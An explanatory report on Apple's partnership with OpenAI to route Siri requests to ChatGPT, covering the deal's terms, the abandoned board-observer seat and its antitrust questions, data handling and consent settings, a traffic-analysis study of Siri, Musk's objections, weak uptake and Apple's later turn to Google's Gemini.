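# Apple's partnership with OpenAI to put ChatGPT in Siri

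## What Apple and OpenAI agreed, and the board seat Apple did not take

In December 2024 Apple let owners of its newer iPhones, iPads and Macs ask questions of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, through Siri. The two companies had announced the plan on 10 June 2024, at Apple's annual developer conference. Elon Musk's companies later brought an antitrust suit over the deal. By September 2026 OpenAI was telling the court that the integration had "dramatically underperformed", as Mendes (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Apple Intelligence users showed little interest in ChatGPT integration*.

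Siri, Apple's assistant, takes requests by voice or text. In the June press release, Apple (2024) promised that Siri would keep track of context from one request to the next and act inside other apps. For example, a user could ask when a relative's flight was landing, and Siri would find the flight details and check them against live tracking.

Apple Intelligence is Apple's name for the generative AI features in its operating systems. They write, summarise and draw on request. Apple offered them free, initially in US English, on the iPhone 15 Pro and Pro Max but not on older iPhones, and on iPads and Macs with an M1 chip or later.

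Many of Apple's models run on the device. For requests that need more computing power, Apple built Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers with Apple's own chips. Apple promised that these servers would never retain a user's data and that outside experts could inspect the code they run. Those promises don't cover requests to ChatGPT, which go to OpenAI.

### The announcement

The optional feature that makes this hand-off, the ChatGPT extension, was to appear in Siri and in Writing Tools, Apple's system-wide helper for text. After asking the user's permission, Siri could send ChatGPT a question, with photos or documents if needed, and show the answer. In Writing Tools, ChatGPT could draft new passages and make images to go with them. Both used GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model at the time. People could use the extension free and without a ChatGPT account. ChatGPT subscribers could link their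 accounts to use their paid features in Apple's software, in which case OpenAI's ordinary data policies would apply.

OpenAI (2024) published an announcement the same day, in nearly the same words. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the companies would "bring ChatGPT to their users in a new way". Neither announcement mentions a price, an investment, a board seat or a promise of exclusivity. According to AppleInsider (2024), Apple was already hinting that it might later add other models, such as Google's Gemini.

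Both companies said only that ChatGPT would come to Siri "later this year". It arrived in December 2024, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI визнала слабкий попит на ChatGPT в інтеграції із Siri* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the later court papers. BGR's *Judge Rules xAI's Lawsuit Against Apple Can Continue* says it came with iOS 18.2. InternetUA reports that, according to the court papers, the contract was non-exclusive and Apple refused OpenAI's request for two years of exclusivity.

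### Who paid whom, and what kind of deal it was

Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, and his deputies did not discuss the financial terms when they presented the deal. A few days later, a Bloomberg story carried by Fortune (2024) reported that people briefed on the matter did not expect the partnership to bring either side meaningful revenue, at least at first. A repost of that story, SATHEE's *Apple to ‘Pay’ OpenAI for ChatGPT Through Distribution, Not Cash*, adds that Apple was not paying OpenAI. On this account, Apple would provide distribution, meaning access to the people who use its devices, and OpenAI would bear the cost of answering their questions in return for the chance to win them as customers.

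These terms come from unnamed people cited by one news organisation, not from documents. According to 凤凰网's *关系是这样破裂的* (2026), a Chinese account of the court filing, OpenAI later told the court it had hoped for a "halo effect" from Apple's brand and more subscriptions, which is consistent with the reported terms.

OpenAI called the deal a partnership, a word the AI industry uses for very different arrangements. In this one, Apple builds OpenAI's service into its products and OpenAI runs the service. Neither company acquires a stake in the other or a say in the other's decisions.

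Apple had no stake in OpenAI. It had invested nothing in the company, as Meyer (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI’s reported decision to let Apple sit in on its board meetings*, while Microsoft had invested $13 billion.

The ChatGPT extension only sends requests to OpenAI and returns the answers. A technology licence would have let Apple build its own products on OpenAI's models or resell them. Microsoft's arrangement was closer to a licence. It had built OpenAI's technology into Windows and its Copilot assistant, and it sold its own customers access to OpenAI's models. Apple moved towards the licence model in January 2026, when it turned to Google's Gemini to power a rebuilt Siri.

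A board seat lets an outside company see its partner's decisions and perhaps vote on them. Apple and OpenAI did not mention a seat for Apple in their June announcements, but three weeks later Bloomberg reported that Apple was about to get one.

### The plan for Phil Schiller

Apple was to get an observer role on OpenAI's board as part of the June agreement, people familiar with the situation told Bloomberg, whose story ran in the South China Morning Post as *Apple poised to get OpenAI board observer role*. Apple had chosen Phil Schiller, its former head of worldwide marketing, who had held the honorary title of Apple Fellow since 2020 and oversaw the App Store, according to Businessworld's *Apple's Phil Schiller to Join OpenAI Board as Observer* (2024). His App Store role matters because iPhone owners get both ChatGPT's app and its competitors' apps there.

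The arrangement was to start later in 2024, and Schiller had not yet attended a meeting, according to the Reuters summary in the Cyprus Mail (2024). Apple and OpenAI both declined to comment to Reuters, so the report of the plan relies on Bloomberg's sources. However, OpenAI's response a week later makes little sense unless something like it was under way.

A director votes on a company's decisions and owes it legal duties. An observer may attend board meetings but cannot vote or exercise a director's other powers. Observers learn which options the board considered, what worried its members, and where the company is likely to go next. That knowledge can be quite valuable to a business partner.

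In November 2023 OpenAI's directors fired Altman without warning Microsoft, which had invested billions in the company. Altman soon returned after a backlash from employees, OpenAI remade its board, and Microsoft obtained a non-voting observer seat. Meyer described the seat as protection against further nasty surprises. Gizmodo reported that Dee Templeton, a senior Microsoft executive, held it from November 2023 until July 2024.

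Schiller's appointment as a board observer would have put Apple level with Microsoft without requiring Apple to invest in OpenAI. Meyer thought the arrangement might not work because the two companies were old rivals, both about to use OpenAI's models in assistants on competing products, and each observer would have had to leave the room whenever the board discussed the other company's business. He also read the plan as a sign that Apple was more committed to OpenAI than it had seemed in June, when Altman sat in the audience instead of appearing on stage. Meyer reasoned that OpenAI would have a special status among Apple's possible suppliers unless Apple took similar seats at Google and Anthropic.

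The plan lasted about a week. On 10 July 2024 Fortune (2024) carried a Bloomberg report that Microsoft was giving up its observer seat. In a letter to OpenAI that Bloomberg had seen, Microsoft wrote that it had witnessed "significant progress" from the new board over eight months, was confident in the company's direction, and no longer believed its "limited role as an observer" was necessary. An OpenAI spokesperson then said that the company would have no board observers after Microsoft left, which meant Apple would not get a seat either.

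OpenAI said it would replace board observers with regular meetings for partners and investors, including the venture capital firms Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures, to share progress and collaborate on safety and security. These meetings give less access than an observer seat because OpenAI chooses what to present, while an observer hears the directors deliberate.

### Does the US ban on shared directors reach observers?

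Competition authorities were already scrutinizing ties between large technology companies and AI developers. In July 2024, according to Fortune, European regulators were preparing to survey Microsoft's rivals about its arrangements with OpenAI, and Britain's regulator was weighing a deeper investigation. US authorities had opened separate inquiries into Microsoft's position in AI and its deal with Inflection AI, an OpenAI competitor. The general fear was that companies that already dominated other platforms would also control access to the best language models.

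Most of that concerned Microsoft and its investment in OpenAI. The problem with an Apple observer would have been access to OpenAI's information. Apple was developing its own models and was open to deals with OpenAI's competitors, and its proposed observer ran the App Store, through which those competitors reached iPhone owners.

The main US rule here is Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law that forbids one person to serve as a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. Lawyers call such an overlap an interlocking directorate, or interlock. A plaintiff does not have to prove that the overlap harmed competition. The rule's purpose, in the words of an appeals court, is "to nip in the bud incipient antitrust violations" by removing the opportunity for them, such as the chance to swap sensitive information.

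Section 8 mentions directors and officers but not observers. Six months after Apple's seat fell through, the federal government told the court in Musk v. Altman how it thought judges should handle that gap. That California suit is separate from the Texas case over Siri. Musk alleged, among many other things, that Microsoft and OpenAI had shared board members, including Templeton. OpenAI answered that the point was moot because Templeton had left.

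The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce antitrust law, argued in their *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (10 January 2025) that an observer "may be" a director under Section 8 "in certain circumstances". They had in mind a company that sends an observer to get into a meeting that Section 8 would otherwise close to it. They relied on earlier rulings in which courts had refused to let a company escape the ban by giving its agent on a competitor's board some other title. Under this approach, the test is whether the company is in substance acting as a director through the person it sends.

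A few lines earlier, the agencies had written more bluntly that nobody can evade liability by serving as an "observer" on a competitor's board. The law firms Cadwalader and BCLP read the statement differently. Cadwalader took it to mean that observers face the same prohibitions as directors and officers. BCLP wrote that the agencies were asking the court to expand the ban, which implies that existing law did not clearly go so far. BCLP's narrower reading seems safer, because a statement of interest is only advice to a judge, and the agencies tied their argument to the facts of each case and took no position on whether Microsoft or OpenAI had broken the law.

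The position was not purely partisan. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) welcomed the filing, and his fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined him. He objected to a different argument in it, about the FTC's power over unfair methods of competition. Cadwalader concluded that the agencies' approach to interlocks between competitors would probably survive the change of administration that month. In November 2025, the Bloomberg Government commentary *Clayton Act Scrutiny’s Rise Calls for Board Interlock Review* (2025) still treated the statement as a signal of closer scrutiny.

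The agencies also rejected OpenAI's argument that a resignation settles the matter. They argued that sensitive information can keep distorting competition for as long as a rival holds it, even after the person who obtained it has left the board. This concern applied to Templeton, who had sat in on meetings, but it does not apply to Schiller if he never attended one.

Even if Schiller had taken the seat, a plaintiff suing Apple would have had to show that Apple and OpenAI were competitors. That was arguable in 2024, since both offered an assistant and developed language models, but only OpenAI sold its models. Section 8 also exempts some small overlaps, including those where either company's competing sales are below two percent of its total sales. Apple included Apple Intelligence free with devices that bring in very large revenue, so it could fairly have argued that its competing sales were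 below two percent.

### Why the seat disappeared

Microsoft's stated reason was that it no longer needed to watch over a board it now trusted. OpenAI said it would have no more observers, but gave no reason and did not comment directly on what Apple or Microsoft had decided. Bloomberg's report contains no explanation from Apple. It describes both companies as having "dropped plans" for board roles, but its only evidence about Apple is the OpenAI spokesperson's remark. Apple may have withdrawn, or OpenAI may have withdrawn the offer.

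Bloomberg's inference that regulators were the cause is plausible. Microsoft was under pressure to show that it kept OpenAI at arm's length, and a second technology giant at OpenAI's board meetings would have drawn more attention to Microsoft. The January 2025 statement came too late to have influenced anyone, but three FTC commissioners had raised the same concern in August 2023. In a case about energy companies, they warned that an observer on a competitor's board could gain access to sensitive information and influence decisions. Lawyers for all three companies could have known of that warning. Still, Microsoft did not mention regulators in the parts of its letter that Bloomberg quoted, and the inquiries Bloomberg listed were not aimed at Apple.

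The rivalry between Apple and Microsoft is the other likely cause. Meyer had predicted trouble a week before the reversal, and barring all observers spared OpenAI from managing two competitors in the same board meetings. No one involved has publicly given this reason either, and both may well have contributed. Apple shipped the ChatGPT extension that December without Schiller's seat, so the seat was not a condition of going ahead.

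## When a request goes to ChatGPT, and what happens to the data

Apple ships the ChatGPT extension switched off, and Siri sends nothing to OpenAI until the user turns it on. One example in Apple's user guide, which MacDailyNews' *How to use Apple Intelligence and ChatGPT with Siri on iPhone* (2024) reproduced, is a person who wants ChatGPT to summarise a lease, open as a PDF in the Files app. On an iPhone with iOS 26, the system Apple released in 2025, the request goes like this:

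1. The user opens the ChatGPT page in Settings, selects Set Up, and either continues without an account or signs in to one.
2. With the lease open, the user says "ask ChatGPT to summarize this document". Siri checks whether the request names ChatGPT. This one does, so Siri doesn't ask whether to use it.
3. Siri does ask for confirmation before the PDF leaves the phone.
4. The phone sends the request and the PDF to an Apple server, which passes them on to OpenAI without the user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.
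5. ChatGPT writes the summary and Siri shows it.

If a user asks a question without naming ChatGPT, Siri judges whether ChatGPT might have a useful answer and, if so, offers to send the question there. *AppleStorm* (Magid, 2025), a study of Siri's network traffic on a Mac, found that requests to ChatGPT pass through Apple's server. Set-up takes several steps, which MacRumors called a layer of friction in *ChatGPT in Siri 'Persistently Underperforming,' Says OpenAI* (2026).

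### Consent when confirmation is off

The Confirm ChatGPT Requests setting, which is on by default, controls Siri's offer to use ChatGPT. If the user turns it off, Siri can send a question to ChatGPT without asking, even when the user never mentioned ChatGPT.

When the setting is on, the user agrees to each request, knowing what it contains. Turning it off means agreeing once, in advance, to every question that Siri may later judge suitable, without knowing which ones those will be. That is still consent, since the user had to find the switch and change it, but it is much weaker. Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* explains how to turn off the confirmation, but its opening statement that users "will be asked before any of your information is shared" is untrue for those who do so.

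Photos and files have more protection than typed or spoken questions. OpenAI's current guide, *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence*, says that Siri on version 26 always asks before sending a photo or file, and an earlier OpenAI help page said the same about files. IronCore Labs, a data-security company, therefore appears to be wrong in its *Privacy Guide to Apple Intelligence with ChatGPT*, which warns that the prompts for images and documents disappear when the user turns confirmation off or mentions ChatGPT by name. In those cases, Siri does skip the prompt for typed and spoken questions.

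Apple has since tightened the design. It released Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant, to the public as part of iOS 27 on 14 September 2026 (Miller, *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*, 2026). The old Siri suggested ChatGPT when the chatbot might help. On a Mac with the new system, ChatGPT answers only when the user specifically asks for it (MacRumors, *Switch Siri AI for ChatGPT on Your Mac*, 2026). On an iPhone, the user can also hold a finger on the text field in the new Siri app, tap "Ask…" and pick ChatGPT from a menu (Mendes, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*, 2026). People who use Siri AI cannot turn confirmation off, but people on version 27 who don't use it still can, through a setting now called Confirm Requests.

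### Other features, and controls for parents and employers

Besides Siri, users can reach ChatGPT through Writing Tools and through visual intelligence, which answers questions about what the camera sees. Apple lets users decide separately whether to use the ChatGPT extension in each. In Writing Tools, the user selects Compose and describes the text they want. In visual intelligence, on an iPhone without Siri AI, the user points the camera at an object and taps Ask. The user starts the request by hand in both cases, so Siri doesn't have to infer what they want. The camera can capture more than the user meant to share, such as a letter next to the object.

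A parent or a company's IT administrator can block the extension through Screen Time, Apple's system of usage limits, so that nobody can turn it back on. IronCore Labs recommended this for children's phones and corporate ones. Employers that pay for ChatGPT also have control over the work account. OpenAI tells employees who can't connect a Business, Enterprise or Edu workspace to contact its administrator, and it doesn't offer the Apple integration to Enterprise and Edu workspaces that use data residency, an option for keeping data in a chosen region. An employee who can't connect a work account can still use the extension without an account, unless the employer blocks the extension on the device.

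### Using ChatGPT with and without an account

The choice in the first step, whether to sign in, affects privacy more than any later prompt. The table combines Apple's current terms with those in OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple’s integrations*.

| | Account-free use | Signed-in use |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI receives | The request, any attachments, a general location, and details such as time zone and device type. Nothing tied to the Apple Account | The same, linked to the user's ChatGPT account |
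| IP address | Hidden | Hidden, but the account identifies the user |
| Storage | None, unless the law requires it | OpenAI may log requests, attachments and session history |
| Training of OpenAI's models | Forbidden | Permitted, depending on the user's settings |
| Whose policy applies | The terms Apple publishes for the extension | OpenAI's privacy policy and the user's ChatGPT settings |

Signed-in users can stop OpenAI from training on their conversations by switching off "Improve the model for everyone" in ChatGPT. Business accounts keep the protections in OpenAI's enterprise terms. The ban on using requests made without an account for training is relevant to a later claim by Musk's companies that Siri's users give OpenAI a data advantage.

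A user who starts a conversation through Siri under the account-free terms can continue it in the ChatGPT app or on the website. OpenAI's ordinary privacy policy then applies, and the user may not notice the change.

The two companies also describe account-free use a little differently. Apple says OpenAI must process the information "solely for the purpose of fulfilling your request", while OpenAI says it processes conversations to give "a safe response" and to comply with the law. Only OpenAI mentions safety, though some safety checking is presumably part of answering any request.

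### How Apple's privacy page changed

Apple has revised its description of the data at least twice. In the 13 May 2025 version of *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, Apple told users without an account that "only the request and attachments" would go to ChatGPT, along with a general location. The 12 December 2025 version adds "limited data associated with the request". Apple gives the user's time zone and country, device type, language and the feature in use as examples, so the list may not be complete.

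None of these details identifies a person on its own. Together they narrow down who the user could be, though far less than an IP address would. Apple says it sends them to get accurate and relevant answers, and a time zone can help with a question about tonight's football. The change may mean that Apple began sending more data, or that it began describing more fully what it already sent.

At the same time, Apple broadened its limits on what OpenAI may store or train on, changing the user's "request" in the May wording to "information" in December, which also covers the added details. Apple also explained that it works out the user's general location by matching the IP address to a region, and passes it on so that OpenAI can prevent fraud and comply with the law.

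Apple also records limited information for every feature that uses ChatGPT, such as the number of requests and the approximate size of each request or response. For requests made through Siri, it also collects information about the request itself, under Siri's separate privacy terms. If users opt in to the Improve Siri and Dictation programme, Apple may also log the audio and transcript of their requests, though not tied to their Apple Account. In the October 2024 test version, whose text appears in 9to5Mac's *This is how Apple’s handling privacy with iOS 18.2’s ChatGPT integration*, Apple said it might log ChatGPT's response too. By May 2025 it had reduced this to metadata about the response. Apple stated in *Our longstanding privacy commitment with Siri* (2025) that it had never used Siri data to build marketing profiles.

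### Personal details inside the request

Hiding an IP address does little to protect the privacy of someone who sends ChatGPT a lease, because the document probably contains the tenant's name, the address of the flat and the rent. IronCore Labs made the same objection using the example of a user who asks for help wording a letter, which may send both the sender's and the recipient's addresses to OpenAI. Apple's terms don't promise to remove such details, and ChatGPT often needs them to answer the request. The privacy of people without an account therefore depends on OpenAI deleting the document after answering.

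Critics also argued that the design pushed people towards signing in, which ends that protection. In *Apple unintelligent for linking Siri to ChatGPT*, Darío Maestro, a lawyer at the privacy group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, described asking Siri about the National Tile Museum and tiling in Portuguese culture during a visit to Lisbon. Each time, Siri offered to send the question to ChatGPT. People who declined got the old Siri, which often had no answer, while those who accepted would eventually reach the limit on free use and see a prompt to log in and upgrade. Maestro concluded that Apple was making customers choose between a lesser product and handing over personal data.

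He was right about the pressure, but when he warned that intimate conversations could end up on OpenAI's servers, he blurred the difference between using ChatGPT signed in and signed out. Under Apple's terms, OpenAI should store conversations only if the user signs in or the law requires it. His complaint about the weak alternative is also less valid now, because Siri AI answers many more questions itself.

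### The court order to keep chat logs

The October 2024 test version barred OpenAI from storing requests, with no exception for storage "required under applicable laws". That exception appears in the version dated 13 May 2025. The same day, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would normally have deleted. The shared date is probably a coincidence, because IronCore Labs quoted the exception in a guide that seems to date from 2024.

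The order came in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), a case that The New York Times and other publishers had brought against OpenAI. The publishers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were more likely to delete their chats. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang had refused a similar request in January, but in May she ordered the company to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

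OpenAI (2025) objected that the publishers had no evidence for their theory, that it already held tens of billions of conversations they could sample, and that the order overrode its users' privacy decisions. District Judge Sidney Stein let the order stand on 26 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The two sides later negotiated an end to the order. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explained in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) that OpenAI's duty to keep new logs stopped on 26 September 2025, but that it had to keep what it had already set aside. The agreement did not cover requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

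No available source shows that the order covered account-free requests from Apple devices. Neither Wang's order nor OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), which lists the customers affected, mentions Apple. The order covered consumer ChatGPT, which OpenAI described to the court as open to anyone "for free and without a login", and that could be taken to include people who use it through Siri. But OpenAI said the order didn't affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because it never stores their prompts. If OpenAI handles Apple's account-free requests the same way, it had nothing to preserve. Apple's ban on storage makes this the more likely reading, but OpenAI's list doesn't put those requests in either group.

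Signed-in users were more exposed. OpenAI confirmed that the order applied to Free, Plus and Pro accounts, so a Siri conversation saved to one of those accounts and deleted that summer may well have stayed on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could see the preserved data. OpenAI was fighting to keep the Times from getting a separate set of 20 million conversations, dated December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). That set ended just before the Siri feature's general release.

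### What AppleStorm found in Siri's traffic

Apple's privacy page describes what should happen to a request. Yoav Magid, a researcher at the security company Lumia, looked at what a Mac actually sent and presented the results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025.

Magid used a Mac running macOS Sequoia with Apple Intelligence switched on. He placed a program called mitmproxy between the computer and the internet to intercept and decode Siri's encrypted traffic. Some of that traffic stayed unreadable because of certificate pinning, a safeguard that makes software reject connections that don't use a particular certificate. He disabled this check inside Siri's process with Frida, a tool for altering programs as they run. Then he gave Siri various prompts and examined the data the Mac sent.

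Magid found that ChatGPT requests go through an Apple server set up for extensions and not straight to OpenAI, which fits Apple's claim that it hides the user's IP address. He also found that when people reach ChatGPT through Siri, their Mac sends a copy of the prompt to Siri's own servers. He considered the copy redundant for the user. In his write-up he described this as happening to Siri's ChatGPT requests in general, but in his conference slides for *AppleStorm* he said only that "some requests" are duplicated, to Siri's search service. The narrower claim is safer to rely on.

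The duplicate goes to Apple, so it gives OpenAI nothing extra. Apple discloses that it collects information about requests made to ChatGPT through Siri, although few readers would guess that this could mean a second copy of the prompt. Magid could watch data leave the Mac, but he had no way to see what Apple's server passed on or what OpenAI kept.

His other findings got most of the publicity. Siri sent Apple the names of installed apps related to a question, details of whatever audio was playing, and the text and recipient's number of WhatsApp messages that users dictated. This data went to Siri's ordinary servers rather than to Private Cloud Compute.

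Lumia reported the problem to Apple in February 2025. By Magid's account, Apple acknowledged it in March and said it would work on a fix, but in July attributed the behaviour to other companies' use of SiriKit, the toolkit that connects their apps to Siri. Magid wasn't persuaded, because he saw the same behaviour with Apple's own iMessage and with a test app he built from Apple's documentation. CyberScoop's *Research reveals possible privacy gaps in Apple Intelligence’s data handling* (2025) reports that Apple "respectfully disagrees" with the research and pointed to SiriKit and Siri's privacy policies. Apple's response at least partly answers the complaint about messages, but it doesn't explain why a ChatGPT prompt needs to go to two places.

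Lumia sells software that monitors companies' AI traffic, so it gains from alarm about such traffic. But its method is open enough for others to repeat, and Apple's reported reply disputes Magid's interpretation more than his observations. Magid tested the old Siri, and his results may not hold for Siri AI.

### Musk's threat to ban Apple devices

Elon Musk objected within hours of the June 2024 announcement. He wrote on X that if Apple built OpenAI's technology into its operating systems, he would ban Apple devices at his companies as "an unacceptable security violation". Visitors would have to leave theirs at the door in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals. Pringle (2024), who collected the posts in *Elon Musk says he’ll lock iPhones in an electromagnetic cage*, noted that Musk's company xAI makes a competing chatbot and that he was already suing OpenAI, which he helped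 found.

Whatever Musk's motives, many security officers would share the strongest version of his concern. An employee's iPhone would have a built-in way to send data to an outside AI company, and the employee would decide what to send, even though the secrets might belong to the employer. Musk added that Apple had "no clue what's actually going on" once OpenAI had the data, and that agreeing to share it means little because nobody reads the terms.

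According to Apple's documentation, OpenAI receives only what a request contains, and only after someone has turned the extension on. Musk's phrase "at the OS level" overstates this by suggesting that OpenAI can see into the phone, and he also called the integration "spyware". An employer can block the extension on phones it manages, but not on a visitor's phone. The Faraday cage would make some sense for visitors' phones, but a visitor can also photograph a document and upload it to any chatbot from any brand of phone, so banning only Apple devices would leave most of that risk in place.

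Musk's concern about consent was better founded. An employee who has turned off confirmation may accidentally send a confidential question to OpenAI. An employee who signs in to a personal account accepts OpenAI's terms for every later request, including those about work.

He was also partly right about what Apple can know. Apple tells users what OpenAI must and must not do with their requests, but it describes no outside inspection of the kind it offers for Private Cloud Compute. "No clue" goes too far, because Apple set the conditions and runs the server that forwards the requests, so it can at least control what OpenAI receives. A researcher with Magid's tools can check part of this from the user's end. But nobody outside OpenAI can check in the same way that the company deletes the lease after summarising it, so a user without an account has to trust that it does.

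## What the deal brought each company, and how they fell out

Apple gave OpenAI distribution by offering ChatGPT inside software that people already used. This gave ChatGPT wider reach than an App Store listing, because iPhone owners did not have to download anything. They did have to turn the extension on, however, and Siri still answered many of their questions itself. ChatGPT therefore had a weaker position than Google has in Apple's Safari browser, where Google is the default and handles searches unless the user chooses another service.

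ChatGPT had been number one in the App Store for most of the previous two years, according to Daring Fireball's *Gurman Reports that OpenAI Is Unhappy With Apple Deal* (2026). The extension could therefore help OpenAI most by reaching people who had never installed the app, or by persuading free users to pay.

### What each company hoped for

When the feature launched in December 2024, Altman said he wanted ChatGPT to be "frictionless and easy to use everywhere", as Enterprise AI World's *12 Days of OpenAI Continues with ChatGPT Apple Integration* reported. OpenAI hoped that many people who came to ChatGPT through the feature would register and subscribe. It thought subscriptions from the deal could eventually bring in billions of dollars a year, according to Bloomberg's *Apple-OpenAI Alliance Frays, Setting Up Possible Legal Fight* (2026). People familiar with the 2024 talks told Bloomberg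 that Apple had encouraged such hopes by comparing the opportunity to its search deal with Google, which brings both companies tens of billions of dollars a year.

The comparison with Google was poor. Google is Safari's default search engine, so it receives searches without users having to choose it, and it earns advertising money from people who pay nothing. OpenAI had to wait for users to turn ChatGPT on, and each new user added to what it paid Microsoft to host the chatbot, as Fortune pointed out in June 2024. Only subscriptions could cover that expense, and Apple took a share of the revenue from those sold through its platforms.

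Apple needed help with questions that Siri couldn't answer, a role for ChatGPT that PBS described as an "answer engine." In Apple's internal tests, ChatGPT was 25% more accurate than Siri and could answer 30% more questions, according to a Bloomberg report that Digital Trends quoted. Apple already had doubts about ChatGPT's privacy standards, but people with knowledge of the decision told Bloomberg that the company felt it had no choice because its own generative features were far from ready.

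ChatGPT was useful to Apple mainly until Siri improved. According to ifeng.com (凤凰网), OpenAI's executives worried that Apple would move quickly to find another AI partner and that OpenAI would lose its head start with Apple's customers.

### What OpenAI told the court

OpenAI's account of the results comes from a filing made public in the Texas case on 23 September 2026. In January 2025, about a month after the launch, OpenAI judged that the feature was off to a slow start and cut its forecast of how many weekly active users it would add. By the time Musk's companies sued in August 2025, "it was clear that Apple's integration of ChatGPT was dramatically underperforming", according to the filing, as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI admits ChatGPT in Siri was ‘dramatically underperforming’*.

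News reports on the filing give no figure for the original forecast, the reduced one or actual use. The Czech report *Propadák jako alibi?* (Homola, 2026) says black bars cover the key numbers. Letem světem Applem's *OpenAI je zklamaná ze zájmu uživatelů Siri o ChatGPT* (2026) also inferred from the context that the figures were probably redacted. The public version of the filing also leaves out parts of the exchanges between the two companies' executives as relations worsened, according to 华侨网's *OpenAI：严重不及预期，对苹果失望* (2026). InternetUA reports that the omissions include parts of talks held in March 2026.

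"Dramatically underperforming" compares use with what OpenAI had hoped for, so without the forecast, the phrase doesn't show how many users OpenAI gained. If OpenAI had expected tens of millions of extra weekly users, it could have missed that target badly and still gained several million.

OpenAI also had a legal reason to call the feature a flop, since a little-used feature is harder to present as a threat to competition. It was asking the judge to decide the case before trial, Mendes reported. But OpenAI had cut its forecast seven months before Musk's companies sued, so it probably didn't invent its disappointment for the court.

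There is little independent evidence of how much people use ChatGPT in Siri. TidBITS's *Do You Use It?* surveyed readers of a long-running Apple newsletter about Apple Intelligence. Of the respondents, 83.8% either had not used the feature or said it had made no difference to them, while 16.2% reported some or major impact. Readers chose whether to take part, and TidBITS warned that they were older and more technically experienced than Apple's customers as a whole. The survey also counted non-users together with people who said the feature had made no difference, so it doesn't measure use directly.

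OpenAI's user studies found that Apple customers were overwhelmingly more likely to open the ChatGPT app than to use ChatGPT through Siri and other Apple features, people familiar with the studies told Bloomberg. Apple records how many requests go to ChatGPT but has not given figures in any of this coverage. The integration therefore probably gets little use, though nobody outside the two companies can say exactly how much.

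### Why the extension disappointed OpenAI

In its filing, OpenAI partly blamed the opt-in set-up. Many customers never change a setting unless prompted. Those who opted in probably already liked ChatGPT, and many would have had the app. The set-up may therefore have screened out the people OpenAI most wanted to reach.

The ChatGPT app was also better than the Siri version. Bloomberg reported that ChatGPT's answers in Siri appeared in a small window with limited information, and that users often had to say the word "ChatGPT" to get one. MacRumors' *OpenAI Considering Legal Action Against Apple Over 'Strained' Siri Partnership* (2026) overstates this as "must", because the old Siri could also suggest ChatGPT unprompted. Still, someone with the app on their home screen had little reason to use Siri for a shorter answer.

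OpenAI's executives put more of the blame on Apple. They had expected ChatGPT to appear in more Apple apps and to be prominent in Siri, and they thought Apple had done too little to advertise the feature. "They have not, and worse, they haven't even made an honest effort," one of them told Bloomberg. That seems unfair, because after the launch Apple added ChatGPT to Image Playground, its app for making pictures, and let ChatGPT analyse what was on the screen.

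Apple's own delays may explain some of the missing integration. Daring Fireball wrote that Apple, too, had expected deeper integration across its apps by then. In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle a class action that accused it of falsely advertising new Siri features, some of which it had still not released.

Weak interest in Apple Intelligence would also have held the extension back. According to TechRadar, OpenAI alleged that barely anyone was using Apple Intelligence. The TidBITS survey partly supports this, since half of the features it covered made a difference to fewer than 10% of respondents. Among these readers, ChatGPT in Siri did better than most of Apple's own features, ranking behind only two photo features and just ahead of Writing Tools.

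The set-up process and the appeal of the ChatGPT app are the most convincing explanations, because they account for low use as well as a shortage of new customers. Low interest in Apple Intelligence limited how many people would see the offer. Poor placement probably mattered too, but OpenAI's executives made that complaint while the company was seeking better terms from Apple. Knowing what share of Apple Intelligence users turned the extension on, and how often they used it afterwards, would help to separate these causes. If few people turned it on, the set-up or a lack of publicity was probably to blame, but if many did and then stopped using it, the problem was more likely the quality of the answers.

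### OpenAI considers suing over the contract

Mark Gurman of Bloomberg reported on 14 May 2026 that OpenAI's lawyers were working with an outside law firm on possible action against Apple. One option was to send a formal notice alleging breach of contract without immediately suing. Attempts to renegotiate the deal had stalled, but OpenAI still hoped to settle out of court. It was unlikely to act until its trial against Musk in California ended.

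Apple and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Reuters confirmed the account with its own source in a story that FBC News published as *OpenAI explores legal options against Apple, source says* (2026). Apple did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

An OpenAI executive told Bloomberg that Apple had refused in 2024 to say exactly what the product would be, and had asked OpenAI to "take a leap of faith and trust us". This helps to explain OpenAI's resentment, but it is a poor basis for a contract claim, because a company that agreed to a deal without knowing how prominent its product would be may have trouble showing that it was promised prominence. Daring Fireball objected that Bloomberg's report didn't identify any term that Apple had broken, and that expecting deeper integration is different from having a contractual right to it. This is a good objection, but the contract is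 not public and may contain promises that neither company has mentioned.

Apple's plans to allow other chatbots were not part of the complaint. Both the executive and the Reuters source accepted that the partnership was never meant to be exclusive.

### Apple turns to Google's Gemini

By then Apple had found another source of AI for Siri. It struck a deal with Google in late 2025 and announced it in January 2026. Apple pays Google roughly $1 billion a year, according to Bloomberg. Apple's own models are now based on Google's Gemini technology, but Siri AI users still talk to Siri, not to Google's Gemini chatbot.

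The arrangement did not end the ChatGPT extension, which Apple said would stay as it was, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly walked away from Apple* (2026). But Apple had added ChatGPT to answer the many questions Siri couldn't, and users will need it less often the more of those questions Siri AI can handle.

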